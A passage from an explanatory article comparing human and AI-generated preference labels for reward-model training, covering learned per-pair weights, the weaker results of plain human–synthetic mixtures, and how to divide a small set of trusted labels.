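Without learned weights, the loss was lowest with the 45,000 human labels alone, higher with both sets combined, and highest with the 110,000 Gemini labels alone. With learned weights, the loss with Gemini's labels alone was much closer to the loss with the human labels alone, and combining the two sets gave a lower loss than either.

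The set of difficult prompts is called "Expert", but its labels are ordinary Arena votes. The target is therefore the preference of Arena's voters. This gives the human training labels an advantage because they come from the same kind of voter. The AI labels might have done better if the target had been verified answers.

The weighted runs also used 3,000 trusted labels that the unweighted runs did not, so the fair comparison is between the weighted combination and the weighted human labels. The combination did better there too, but it had more than three times as many pairs. The experiment therefore shows that adding cheap AI labels to a fixed number of human labels can help, not that an AI label is as good as a human one.

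Learned weights helped even more when the target differed from the training data. A model trained on all 155,577 human-labeled Arena pairs had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding pairs, whose labels came from qualified annotators or checked solutions. That is only slightly better than the loss of 0.693 from giving both responses in every pair the same score. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557.

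Calculating the weights takes a lot of computation, but a team doesn't have to repeat it for every model. The researchers also trained a small formula that predicts a pair's weight from its text. They fitted it with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and weighting data with it improved results both for models of up to 7 billion parameters and for pairs outside its training data.

### Why plain mixtures disappoint

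Banerjee and colleagues also trained on mixtures of human and synthetic data, with less success. They spent $13,000 on each mixture, and put between 95% and 99% of the money into human data. Because synthetic pairs cost so little, even these lopsided budgets bought more synthetic pairs than human ones:

| Split of the budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% human, 5% synthetic | 9,500 | about 64,000 |
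| 99% human, 1% synthetic | 9,900 | about 13,000 |

Almost every mixture had a lower average win rate than the better of the two sources alone, and some did worse than both. For Llama on summarization, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Qwen on helpfulness came closest to being an exception. At two of the splits, the better of two runs slightly beat the best human result, but the average did not.

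These results conflict less with the Arena experiment than they seem to. In both, simply pooling human and AI labels failed to beat the better source alone. The Arena mixture worked because it used learned weights, which Banerjee and colleagues did not try.

The synthetic data also differed more from the human data in their experiment. The two Arena datasets had the same kinds of prompts and responses and differed only in their labels. In Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures, the prompts and responses differed too, so each summarization policy learned to imitate two sets of summaries with different styles and lengths. This could explain how a mixture can do worse than either source, which would be surprising if only the labels differed.

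The comparison was also slightly biased against the mixtures, because the researchers compared them with the best synthetic result at any budget, which they could identify only after testing several budgets. They ran each mixture twice, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Dividing the trusted labels

A team with a few thousand trusted labels can train on them, use them to correct or weight other labels, or keep them for testing. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* tests the first two uses with science, mathematics and coding pairs. The researchers added some of these pairs to 33,000 Arena pairs for ordinary training and used the others as the target set for learning weights. At every budget they tried, the best split put 250 pairs in the target set and the rest in training.

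The test labels have to stay out of both. In several of the Arena runs, the loss on the target set kept falling after the loss on the test pairs had stopped improving, because the weights had begun to overfit the target set. A team that checked only the target set would have missed this.
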